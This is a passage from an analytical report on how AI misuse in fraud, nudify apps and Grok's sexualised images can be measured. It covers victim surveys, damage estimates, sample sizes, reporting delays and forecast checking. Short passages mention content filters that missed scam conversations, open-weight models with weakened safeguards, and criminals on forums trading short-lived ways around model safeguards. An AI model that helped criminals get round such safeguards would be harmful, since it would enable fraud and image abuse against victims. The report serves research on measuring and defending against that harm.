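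To narrow this uncertainty, researchers need to survey victims of frauds where it is already known whether AI was used. Police could identify solved cases in which the offenders' phones show this. Interviewers could then ask the victims whether they thought AI was used, without telling them what the police had found. If 50 of 100 victims of AI-enabled fraud recognised it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recognition rate would be about 40 to 60 per cent. If 5 of 100 victims of fraud without AI wrongly suspected it, the interval for false attribution would be 2 to 11 per cent. These estimates would be rough, because solved cases aren't typical and victims may have learned about the AI from the investigation, but they would still be better than guesses.

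### Who knows which model it was?

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system. They acknowledge that publicised incidents may be unrepresentative, but for fraud and fake nudes the finding is almost true by definition, because the victim receives a message, a voice or a picture. These seldom carry the name of the model that made them.

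Offenders know, at least roughly, whether AI was used and which model. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian compounds that run romance-baiting scams, in which a supposed friend or lover persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Most of the workers were survivors of human trafficking. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance.

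These 34 people are not a random sample, since the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. But if all the compounds work this way, nearly all their victims have read text from ChatGPT. The FBI labelled only 2.7 per cent of romance complaints and 6.0 per cent of investment complaints as AI-related in 2025. Even if only half of all complaints in each category came from victims of such compounds, at most about 5 per cent of those romance victims and 12 per cent of those investment victims recognised AI and mentioned it. Even the most pessimistic column of the table above may therefore be too optimistic for this kind of scam.

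Companies that run a model on their own servers can check their logs for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have closed for misuse, which can link a model to a particular operation. However, each company sees only its own customers, and its logs record what someone asked for but not whether a victim later paid. Misuse can also look innocent, as when someone asks a model to make a message sound warmer. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them. Operators may also hide where they are. Of the 34 insiders, 30 said that operators had instructions to hide their location with a VPN. The number of accounts in a threat report therefore depends heavily on how hard the company looked.

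Watermarks and provenance data can identify a generator from the file itself. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output and matching software can detect. Provenance data, such as those under the C2PA standard, are a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Loth and colleagues favour provenance systems because people are bad at detecting AI text. Both methods work only if the file survives with its watermark or provenance data. A screenshot usually loses the provenance data, and a phone call leaves no file unless someone records it.

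Resellers make clips harder to trace. Shykula and colleagues used one platform, Higgsfield, to reach four commercial video generators, and got clips without visible watermarks. A generator's developer might have records of only the platform as a customer, so investigators would need the platform's records too.

A seized phone or laptop can be the best evidence, because it may contain the app, the prompts and the messages to the victim. But police obtain devices only when they find an offender. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 per cent of romance-baiting scammers are ever caught.

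When an offender runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the provider has no log of its use, and the offender can often disable the watermark too. In AISI's fraud evaluation, the ready-to-use answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Threat reports from OpenAI or Anthropic can't show how often criminals use these models. The compounds' preference for ChatGPT suggests that closed models matter too, because translating and polishing text don't require a model that complies with openly criminal requests.

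### Nudify apps and the models behind them

Even a boy who can name the nudify app he used may not know which model produced the picture, because an app can send photographs to another company's model and its developer can switch models without telling users.

Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 nudify apps that a 13-year-old's accounts could access. The American watchdog set up four accounts for an imaginary boy of that age, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. It searched the app stores for 14 terms, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps returned by each permitted search, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. The accounts with parental controls could still download dozens of the nudify apps, because both stores base age ratings on developers'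 descriptions of their own apps.

According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Neither figure measures misuse, because many people download a face-swap or video app for other purposes, and one person can download several. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the 135 also include apps that only add a bikini or lingerie. The investigation is good evidence that a teenager can easily get such an app, but it doesn't show how many teenagers use one on a classmate.

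Many of these apps don't look like nudify apps. Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores* reports that 109 of the 155 face-swap apps that researchers tested could make fake intimate images. One of the researchers, Eric Zeng of Georgetown University, said the underlying models were not designed to prevent this. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) describes apps that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features to get through Apple's review. Apple removed 19 of them.

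This complicates both evaluations and surveys. An evaluator who tests only well-known models may miss the ones inside these apps. The UK AI Security Institute plans to extend its evaluations to consumer apps built on other models, which should help. Survey designers can ask people who admit making images which app they used, but a boy who thinks he used a photo editor might answer "no" to a question about "nudify apps". To match apps to models, researchers would need the app developers' records or the cooperation of the companies that supply the models.

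Removing an app from the stores doesn't necessarily stop people from using it either. The Tech Transparency Project found that removed apps still worked on its test phones. A survey taken shortly after a ban could therefore find little change even if the ban had ended new downloads.

### Three million images from Grok

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X made sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In this case, it was clear which model was used. X had introduced a feature that let users edit a picture with one click, and many used it on photographs of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of them showed children.

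The campaign group extrapolated these totals from a sample. The figure for children is probably less precise than the main one, because only about one sexualised image in 130 showed a child. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "nude", so the total can't be compared directly with surveys about fake nudes.

The 3 million images would show 300,000 victims if users made an average of ten images of each person, or 30,000 if they made an average of a hundred. Some images may show imaginary people or users who edited pictures of themselves.

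The large surveys of AI-generated sexual images can't provide the missing number. Common Sense Media finished surveying American teenagers in December 2025. Cubitt and colleagues surveyed young Australians in March and April 2026, but their figure covers all of childhood and every AI tool. Adding a question about Grok to a general survey would not have helped much, because even if there were 300,000 adult victims and all lived in the United States, a sample the size of Gallup's would include only about six of them.

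Starting from the images would be better. Researchers could take a random sample of the public posts, count how many different real people appear in them, and invite them to answer questions about what happened. That would produce an estimate of the number of victims and some evidence of harm, although people who had deleted their accounts would be hard to reach.

The problem continued after the first wave of publicity. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation still found explicit images on the platform. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its own Grok investigation in October.

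### Would the crime have happened anyway?

Even for the Grok images, knowing which model was used doesn't tell us how much abuse it caused. Five days after the estimate of 3 million, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent. A man determined to make such an image could have used one of these apps, but someone who used Grok because the button was next to a woman's picture might never have looked for one. Many of the images would probably not have been made without Grok, but some would have been made with another app.

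A scammer can use AI without it changing the outcome. A Malaysian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that the workers had scripted dialogues and "just had to copy and paste". Suppose a worker pastes one of those messages into ChatGPT, asks for a warmer tone and sends the result to a victim, who invests $20,000. The worker's phone would prove that he used AI, and OpenAI's logs could confirm which model. But if the victim would have believed the original script, AI did not cause the loss. Such scams were already profitable before language models became a standard tool in the compounds in 2024.

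The share of AI-enabled crimes that AI caused depends on uplift. If scammers approach the same number of people as before, and AI puts off nobody whom the old script would have deceived:

share caused by AI = 1 − 1/uplift

If AI polishing raises the number of victims from 100 to 110, the uplift is 1.1 and AI caused 10 of the 110 frauds, or 9 per cent. With an uplift of 2, AI caused 50 per cent of the frauds.

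A trial by Gressel and colleagues seems to suggest a high uplift. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two strangers, one of whom was secretly a language model, and each stranger then asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 per cent and the humans 18 per cent, a ratio of about 2.6, which would imply that AI caused 61 per cent of successes. But those percentages represent only ten people and four, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 27 to 65 and 7 to 39 per cent. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a different app from the model's. The trial also didn't include human partners who used ChatGPT for help, which is how scam compounds mostly work.

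*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with phishing emails that criminals had used. Its 70 participants found the AI-written ones less suspicious. That comparison is closer to real crime, but the ratings don't show how many people would have clicked a link. If the criminals' emails came from victims' reports, they may also have been less convincing than average, since people don't report emails they never recognise as fraud.

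AI can also cause fraud without being more persuasive than a person. Workers in the compounds use it to write in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, among other languages. A Brazilian victim might have believed a human-written script just as readily, but without translation software nobody in the compound could have written to her in Portuguese. In other cases AI may only replace workers. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. If that changes, a gang could automate most of its conversations and defraud the same number of people as before.

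If AI was actually involved in 3 to 48 per cent of the scams in Gallup's survey, and was responsible for 9 to 61 per cent of those, it would have caused between 0.3 and 29 per cent of all the scams in the survey. Asking victims more questions could narrow the first range but would do little to narrow the second, which requires trials or comparisons between periods or places with different access to AI.

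## Could a survey detect an AI-caused rise in crime, and how soon?

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for GovAI (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), estimates that the world would lose roughly another $100 billion a year if AI made cybercrime 20 per cent more damaging. It also concludes that estimates of global damage are too uncertain to show such a rise. The amount matters because some AI developers and lawmakers define unacceptable risk in dollars. OpenAI's safety framework defines catastrophic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Californian law and the AI company xAI use $1 billion, which a rise of only 0.2 per cent would reach.

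A national survey might show a rise that a global total can't, because a similar sample of people answers the same questions every year. But it may not show the rise soon enough to be useful.

### GovAI's $500 billion baseline

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime damage, which range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The highest come from economic models. One model by RAND, an American research organisation, implies $22.5 trillion, or about 22 per cent of world output. It assumes that every firm in an industry loses the same share of revenue as firms in a database of some 900 unusually serious incidents.

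Estimating total losses from complaint data requires guessing how many victims report. The FBI received complaints of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Scaled up to the world economy, that is about $70 billion if nine in ten victims report and $630 billion if one in ten does. Victimization surveys avoid this guess because they also reach victims who never reported, so Lukosiute and colleagues base their estimate on two such surveys.

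The estimate for businesses uses the British government's 2025 survey of 2,180 firms. The survey found that 43 per cent had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16 per cent of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. Its worst incident cost each affected firm £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per British business, including those that lost nothing.

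The data for individuals come from a 2020 survey of 11,953 people, which *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022) describes as the first large, nationally representative academic survey of its kind in the United States. It covered six crimes: bank or card fraud, goods that never arrived, buyers who never paid, extortion, advance-fee fraud (the victim pays a fee to receive a larger sum that never comes) and overpayment scams (the victim "refunds" part of a payment that turns out to be fake). The average loss was $49 per adult, and bank and card fraud made up 78 per cent of it.

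Lukosiute and colleagues then scale both figures up to the world:

| Step | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **Businesses:** average cost of the worst incident | | $726 |
| Add the year's other incidents | 3 | $2,178 |
| All British businesses with employees | 1.43 million | $3.1bn |
| Add the public sector | 1.8 | $5.6bn |
| Britain to the world, by GDP | 32 | $179bn |
| **Individuals:** average loss from six crimes | | $49 |
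| Inflation from 2020 to 2024 | 1.25 | $62 |
| Add crimes the survey left out | 1 ÷ 0.30 | $205 |
| All American adults | 267 million | $55bn |
| United States to the world, by GDP | 3.8 | $208bn |

They round each total to $200 billion and add $100 billion for defence, which is half of what market-research firms estimate the world spends on cybersecurity. They assume the other half pays for responding to attacks, which the business figure already includes. The result is $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion based on their judgement rather than a calculation.

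A 20 per cent rise would move the estimate to $600 billion and the interval to between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, which overlaps almost entirely with the old one. Even if damage doubled, the new estimate would only reach the top of the old interval. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore accept that they can't detect AI's effect from the total, and they propose tracking other signs of criminals' AI use.

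A 20 per cent rise adds $100 billion only if it also applies to security budgets. If AI increased only losses and the cost of responding to attacks, those would have to rise by 25 per cent to add the same amount.

### The weakest assumptions

The factor of 3 for repeat incidents has the least support. The British survey asks firms what their worst incident cost, but not what all their incidents cost. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that firms with any breach had about 20 in the year. Global business losses would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost the same. The higher figure is above the top of the interval for all losses. As Lukosiute and colleagues argue, the total is probably nearer the low end, since a firm's worst incident is likely to account for much of its annual loss. But nothing in the survey supports choosing 3 over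 1.5 or 6. The survey could measure this factor by also asking firms for the total cost of the year's incidents.

The 1.8 for the public sector is also doubtful. It is based on government spending equalling about 44 per cent of British GDP. Much of that spending is pensions and benefits, which go to households and don't create more offices or hospitals for criminals to attack. Leaving out the public sector would cut the business figure to about $100 billion.

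The largest problem with the estimate of individual losses is the crimes that Breen and colleagues didn't ask about. The six crimes in their survey made up about 30 per cent of cybercrimes against individuals in the FBI's complaints from around 2019, but only 14 per cent in 2024. The GovAI table lists 14 per cent, but the calculation uses 30. Using 14 per cent would put individual losses at about $445 billion and total losses at about $745 billion.

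Both percentages are shares of complaints, so applying them to dollars assumes the missing crimes cost as much per victim as the six in the survey. They probably cost more, since investment fraud, which isn't one of the six, made up 7 per cent of complaints to the FBI in 2025 but 41 per cent of the losses. This step also relies on complaint data, which Lukosiute and colleagues had chosen surveys to avoid.

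Scaling by GDP assumes that people everywhere lose the same share of their income to cybercrime as Americans do. This is implausible for losses that are mostly bank and card fraud, because card use and bank security vary greatly between countries. Attackers also target some countries more than others. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the security firm Kaspersky, which finds less ransomware than average in Russia and its neighbours, probably because many of the gangs are based there.

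As a rough check, Lukosiute and colleagues also estimated what scam compounds earn. If 370,000 workers each brought in $25,000 a month, the lowest quota that former workers reported, the compounds would take $111 billion a year, but workers may often miss their quotas. The prices gangs charge to release or sell workers imply yearly earnings of at most $35 billion. The researchers suspect the truth lies between these figures. That range is compatible with $200 billion in losses from all crimes against individuals, but does little to confirm that total.

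Most of these errors affect the estimated level of damage much more than its estimated growth. If the factor of 3 should be 6, it should be 6 in both years, and the growth rate stays the same. A 20 per cent rise may therefore be detectable despite the huge interval around the global total. A forecaster can ignore the total and compare two waves of a single survey, if the survey is large enough.

### How many people would a survey have to ask?

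Researchers can work out the necessary sample in advance. Let p₁ be the prevalence of a crime in the first wave and p₂ its prevalence in the second. If each wave is a simple random sample, the number of respondents needed per wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual standard of statistical significance, a 5 per cent chance of finding a change when there was none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real.

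For goods that never arrived, Breen and colleagues' prevalence was 3.205 per cent, so a 20 per cent rise would take it to 3.846 per cent. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0680 / 0.00641², or about 13,000 people. Rarer crimes require far more:

| Crime | Prevalence | Respondents per wave to detect a 20% rise | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods never arrived | 3.205% | 13,000 | 700 |
| Bank or card fraud with a loss | 1.082% | 39,000 | 2,100 |
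| Buyer never paid | 0.344% | 125,000 | 6,800 |
| Advance-fee fraud | 0.280% | 154,000 | 8,400 |
| Extortion | 0.116% | 370,000 | 20,000 |
| Overpayment scam | 0.052% | 830,000 | 45,000 |

Whether a survey can detect a rise in crime depends on the number of victims in its sample. The first wave needs about 430 victims to detect a 20 per cent rise, but only about 24 to detect a doubling, however rare the crime.

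The England and Wales survey, with 31,350 interviews, could therefore detect a 20 per cent rise only in crimes that affect at least 1.4 per cent of adults, or about 670,000 people. To detect the same rise in extortion, if it were as common as in America, the survey would have to pool 12 years of interviews for each wave. Even the main American crime survey, which interviewed 226,480 people in 2023, would be too small to detect that rise.

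These figures are minimums because real surveys are not simple random samples. If weighting and clustering interviews in the same areas increase the variance by 50%, the 13,000 becomes 19,500.

False positives can do much more damage. If 1 per cent of people who have never suffered extortion said they had, they would outnumber the real victims by more than eight to one. They would also add so much random variation that detecting a 20 per cent rise in extortion would take 3.3 million respondents per wave.

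Asking about AI directly makes a large change easier to detect. Gallup's results imply that about 6 per cent of American adults lost money to scams in 2025, and that 0.7 per cent lost money to a scam they believed had used AI. If the number of AI-enabled scams doubled and nothing else changed, the share of adults losing money to any scam would rise from 6 to about 6.7 per cent, and detecting that would take some 18,000 respondents per wave. The share reporting an AI scam would double to 1.4 per cent, and detecting that would take only about 3,300. But that share would also double if victims became twice as likely to recognise that a scam used AI.

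Surveys are much worse at detecting a rise in money lost, because a few very large losses dominate the totals.

### Changes that surveys have detected

Australia's cybercrime survey has about 10,000 respondents a year. It found that fraud rose from 9.7 to 11.1 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and according to the formula, detecting a rise of that size requires about 7,500 respondents. Voce and Morgan also found that the share of respondents who had a ransomware attack with obvious signs on their device rose from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent. They note that ransomware reports to the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, also became more frequent. A survey can evidently detect changes of this size in common crimes.

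Such changes are harder to interpret. Fraud rose in 2025, but it had fallen between 2023 and 2024, according to a summary of the 2024 results from Roy Morgan, the company that carried out the fieldwork. AI tools improved in both years, so their progress alone can't explain why fraud fell and then rose.

Figures for England and Wales also fluctuate. ONS reported 31 per cent more fraud in the year to March 2025 than in the year before. For the year to June 2025, it reported a rise of 14 per cent, even though the two periods share nine months of interviews. The latest totals were nearly the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 million incidents, so most of the difference in growth came from the comparison years, which had 3.2 million and about 3.6 million. Because moving the dates by three months can halve the growth rate, an analyst who sees a 20 per cent rise in one year should be cautious about attributing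 it to a new AI model.

Changing a survey's questionnaire can also make crime appear to rise or fall. The share of people in England and Wales who had experienced domestic abuse in the past year rose from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent in the year to March 2026. ONS believes that some of the rise was real but that changes to the questionnaire probably affected its size, and says it is too early to tell whether the higher level will last. Adding questions about AI could create the same problem if they prompt people to remember frauds they would not otherwise have mentioned.

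### Five sources of delay

Five things have to happen between a model's release and a survey result that reflects its misuse. Criminals have to adopt the model and use it on victims, the crimes have to fall within a survey's recall period, interviewers have to finish their fieldwork, and statisticians have to publish the results.

Criminals may take weeks or years to adopt a new AI tool. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds were using it every day by late 2024, but interviews with them don't show when they started. If criminals need a model without safeguards, they may have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up with closed models.

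The time between a criminal adopting an AI tool and someone becoming a victim depends on the crime. A scammer who clones a voice can take a victim's money the same day. A romance scammer may write to someone for months before asking for money, and the victim may take longer still to realise it is gone.

The recall period and fieldwork overlap, and their combined effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January 2027, criminals start using it on 1 July, and fraud immediately rises by 20 per cent and stays there. Interviewers in England and Wales work throughout the year and ask about the previous 12 months. Someone they interview in August 2027 will therefore describe a period that falls almost entirely before the rise. If results come out about four months after the last interview, as they did in October 2026, this is how much of the rise they would show:

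| Interviews | Results published | Rise above the old level |
|---|---|---|
| January–December 2027 | April 2028 | 2.5% |
| July 2027–June 2028 | October 2028 | 10% |
| January–December 2028 | April 2029 | 17.5% |
| July 2028–June 2029 | October 2029 | 20% |

In 2026, ONS described an 11 per cent rise in fraud as an increase, so the first realistic chance of detecting this rise would be in October 2028, almost 22 months after the model's release. ONS compares each year with the one before, so it would announce a rise of 10 per cent in October 2028 and another of 9 per cent a year later. Readers of the headline figures might never learn that fraud had risen by 20 per cent in total. Researchers should instead compare new results with the last year before the release.

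Publishing a survey's results can take longer than conducting the interviews. The Australian Institute of Criminology asked its questions about AI in July and August 2024. It published that year's main survey results, *Cybercrime in Australia 2024*, in August 2025, and *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* in February 2026, 18 months after the fieldwork. The AI questions were mostly about people's fears. If the institute had asked about victimization in the past 12 months, some of the crimes would have been two and a half years old when the results came out.

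AI models change a great deal in 18 months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

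The exact multiple is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that other ways of treating the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would still put the increase anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, not crimes, and a time horizon 32 times as long doesn't mean 32 times as much fraud. A scammer who needed a warm message in Portuguese could already get one from a model in 2024, and a model that can work alone for a day may write it no better. A survey from 2024 could still be informative about crimes like this. It would be a much poorer guide to hacking, where attackers lack the ability to complete long tasks without help.

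### How quickly do the main surveys report?

The official surveys vary widely in how often they run and how long they take to report:

| Survey | Interviews | Results published | Time from last interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, main results | July 2025–June 2026 | October 2026 | Under 4 months |
| England and Wales, detailed fraud report | Year to March 2025 | March 2026 | 12 months |
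| Australia, main results | May–July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |
| Australia, AI questions | July–August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| United States, identity theft | 2021 | October 2023 | About 2 years |
| United States, fraud | 2017 | April 2021 | Over 3 years |
| Gallup | January–February 2026 | By June 2026 | 4 months |
| Pew Research Center | April 2025 | July 2025 | Over 3 months |

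England and Wales has the fastest official results, but only for broad categories of crime. *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), which describes the victims and circumstances of fraud, came out a year after the interviews it covers. ONS's *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales appendix tables* (2026), which break fraud down by type and victim characteristics, appear once a year, with the next due in October 2027. If ONS added a question about AI, the answers might well appear in one of these slower publications.

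The American surveys in the table are occasional supplements to the main crime survey. In 2026, the Consumer Federation of America was still relying on the 2017 fraud survey for its estimates.

Polling companies are faster because they keep panels of people who have already agreed to answer questions. Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) surveyed 9,397 adults within a week in April and came out on 31 July. A fast survey can still use a random sample instead of an opt-in one. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. Ipsos does the same for the British panel behind *Public attitudes to cyber crime and fraud*, and lends equipment to households that are not online.

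Pew asked whether respondents had ever experienced various online scams or attacks, and 73 per cent had experienced at least one. That figure can hardly fall, and it could keep rising while yearly crime declined. Gallup asked about the previous calendar year. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) was discussing Gallup's results by late June, less than six months after the year ended.

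Asking a panel every month about the previous month would speed up detection only of large rises, because each wave would contain few victims. If 6 per cent of people lose money to a scam in a year, roughly 0.5 per cent do so in a month. In a panel of 5,000, that is 25 people, just enough to detect a doubling from one month to the next. To collect the 430 victims needed to detect a 20 per cent rise, the panel would have to run for about 17 months before the change and another 17 after it, so monthly questions would save no time.

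Asking the same people repeatedly makes bounded interviews possible, which reduces telescoping. But the questions may make panel members more alert to AI scams, and those who stay for years may differ from those who leave.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A panel that tested six crimes for a change every month would make 72 comparisons a year, and about three or four would be statistically significant by chance alone. Researchers can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they then need more respondents or a larger change to detect a rise.

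### Old forecasts and current models

Delay does little harm when a survey is used to check an old forecast. If someone predicts in January 2027 that phone impersonators will cheat 212,000 people that year, a result published in 2029 tests the prediction as well as one published in 2028. The forecaster can use it to correct the next forecast, for instance by assuming slower adoption. A record of past errors is still useful, even though the correction may not carry over perfectly to a newer model.

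A developer deciding this month whether to restrict a model can't wait for that result. In the example above, the first detectable sign of a 20 per cent rise in fraud arrived almost 22 months after release. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and criminals could have moved to another one. The developer could not have recalled an open-weight model even if the survey result had arrived within a week. Decisions about a current model therefore have to rest on capability evaluations and whatever usage data and police reports are available at the time.

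Late results are more useful for decisions that take years anyway. A government considering whether banks should hold suspicious payments for a day still needs to know how much people lose to impersonators after a new model comes out.

Researchers can't shorten most of the delay, but they can avoid adding to it by asking about AI early, because a question first asked after a model's release has no earlier wave for comparison. Gallup's question about AI has produced one estimate so far, for 2025, and can't show a change until Gallup asks it again in the same words.

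## When predictions and observed harm disagree, which is wrong?

If a survey contradicts a forecast, the mistake could be in the capability evaluation behind the forecast, in the forecaster's assumptions about criminals, or in the survey. No published study seems to have compared a forecast based on a capability evaluation with a victimization survey. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) comes closest, comparing the threats that deepfake researchers had prepared for with the harm later recorded.

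### Raza's comparison

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the elections of 2024. The World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In a Michigan Public report (2024), Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, described the nightmare scenario as a bombshell fake released around election day.

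Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding an election in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union that year. This is a weaker test of the three forecasts than it sounds, because none of them gave a probability or a measurable quantity, and a fake that moved half a per cent of voters would be very hard to detect among a campaign's other effects. Raza also counts only video. The most-cited possible exception, a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, was audio and came out in 2023.

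To measure what researchers had prepared for, Raza collected 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. A program sorted them by keywords in their titles and abstracts. It put 49 in a residual category, which included overviews of the field and work on watermarks, and the other 389 under five threats:

| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
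| Intimate images made by peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the voice papers tested recordings, so they were a poor match for scams that happen during a phone call.

Raza's evidence of harm came from FBI complaints, the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of abuse material, the AI Incident Database, research on victims, and well-documented cases. One was a wave of fake nudes in 2024 at more than 500 South Korean schools, where over 80 per cent of identified suspects were minors. In another, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Raza concludes that most of the harm came from intimate images and voice-clone fraud, and that researchers had largely prepared for other harms.

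### How well does the comparison hold up?

The 71 per cent figure overstates the focus on politicians, because the program counts any paper that relies on one of the standard face-swap datasets as research on public figures. Raza lists ten such datasets but describes only two as showing public figures or celebrities. Several of the others show actors or unidentified people. A detector trained on paid actors might also work on a fake video of a classmate, but Raza found no paper that trained a detector on these datasets and then tested it on intimate images, live calls or material from messaging apps.

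Nobody checked the program's sorting against a hand-labelled sample either, but Raza made it resolve ties in favour of the neglected threats, and calculates that public-figure video would still have about half the papers if every doubtful classification were wrong. The collection includes few papers from security and human–computer interaction conferences, where work on intimate images is more likely to appear. The true number of papers on intimate images is therefore probably higher than one, but it would have to be far higher to close the gap.

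A more basic problem is that choosing a research topic is not the same as forecasting harm. Raza attributes the imbalance to face-swap datasets being easy to share and familiar to reviewers, whereas researchers can't circulate intimate pictures of real victims. If that is right, the 276 papers mostly reflect what was practical to study. Even with perfect foresight, researchers might not have divided their papers in proportion to the harm, because some threats are harder to detect or do more damage per case.

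The harm figures depend on what people report and search for. Raza uses the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos as evidence about images made by peers, but the count doesn't show who made the videos. Raza says the Korean cases had thousands of victims, but an education ministry count in the reference list has 799 students and 31 teachers. Raza puts losses from fraud with synthetic media in the billions, but the FBI's total for AI-related losses was $893 million, and less than 1 per cent of that came from "distress" calls. The recorded losses therefore don't show that voice cloning was one of the two main harms.

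The comparison barely uses surveys. The main one Raza cites is a 2018 review of research on sexual violence and technology, which predates nudify apps. Later surveys strengthen the argument about intimate images, since 7 per cent of adults in the RMIT-led study reported AI-generated image abuse. Detection researchers seem to have neglected a common harm, but that is evidence about their priorities and doesn't establish whether a capability evaluation would have predicted the harm any better.

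### When the predicted harm doesn't appear

Image recognition has an older example of a danger that hasn't materialised. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, carefully calculated changes to a picture can make a program misidentify it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda counted more than 7,700 later works that cite that paper and discuss such "adversarial examples" in image classification. Yet they describe a striking lack of documented cases in which an attacker used these calculated changes to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

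The technique worked in the laboratory, so the tests weren't wrong about what was possible. A forecaster who finds less harm than predicted has at least six explanations to consider, and each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The evaluation overstated ability | In a realistic trial, people with the model do no better than people without it |
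| Safeguards worked | Companies block many attempts, and misuse jumps when an equally capable model appears without safeguards |
| Criminals had not adopted the tool | Seized devices show little use of AI, even where capable models without safeguards are easy to get |
| AI replaced other methods | Seized devices show heavy use of AI, but the number of attempts and the success rate stay the same |
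| Defenders improved | Attempts increase, but a smaller share succeed |
| The survey missed the harm | Banks or other independent sources record more victims while the survey figure stays flat |

A survey alone can't show whether a steady number of victims means that AI added no harm or that better defences offset it. Suppose a survey finds 20,000 victims of phone impersonation in each of two years. Criminals may have made a million calls each year and succeeded in 2 per cent of them, but switched from imitating voices themselves to using AI clones in the second year. Or they may have doubled their calls to two million while banks halved the success rate by stopping payments. Phone companies' records of scam calls would help show which happened. The difference matters because, in the second case, the number of victims would double if the banks relaxed their checks.

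To detect replacement, a trial needs one group that uses criminals' existing scripts, as well as one that starts from nothing.

### Evidence from cybercrime forums

Some of the best evidence on adoption comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They collected 97,895 cybercrime forum threads that mentioned AI, posted between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Adoption was patchy. Beginners gained little from coding assistants, partly because ready-made attack scripts were already in circulation. People who could already program used AI much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, which criminals had largely automated before they used AI.

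These findings support both slow adoption and replacement. Hughes and colleagues also think safeguards helped. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. But safeguards can't explain everything, because sellers also advertised chatbots without any, and there was no significant evidence that these helped beginners. The products may just have been bad. The apparent developers of one admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model that anyone could use.

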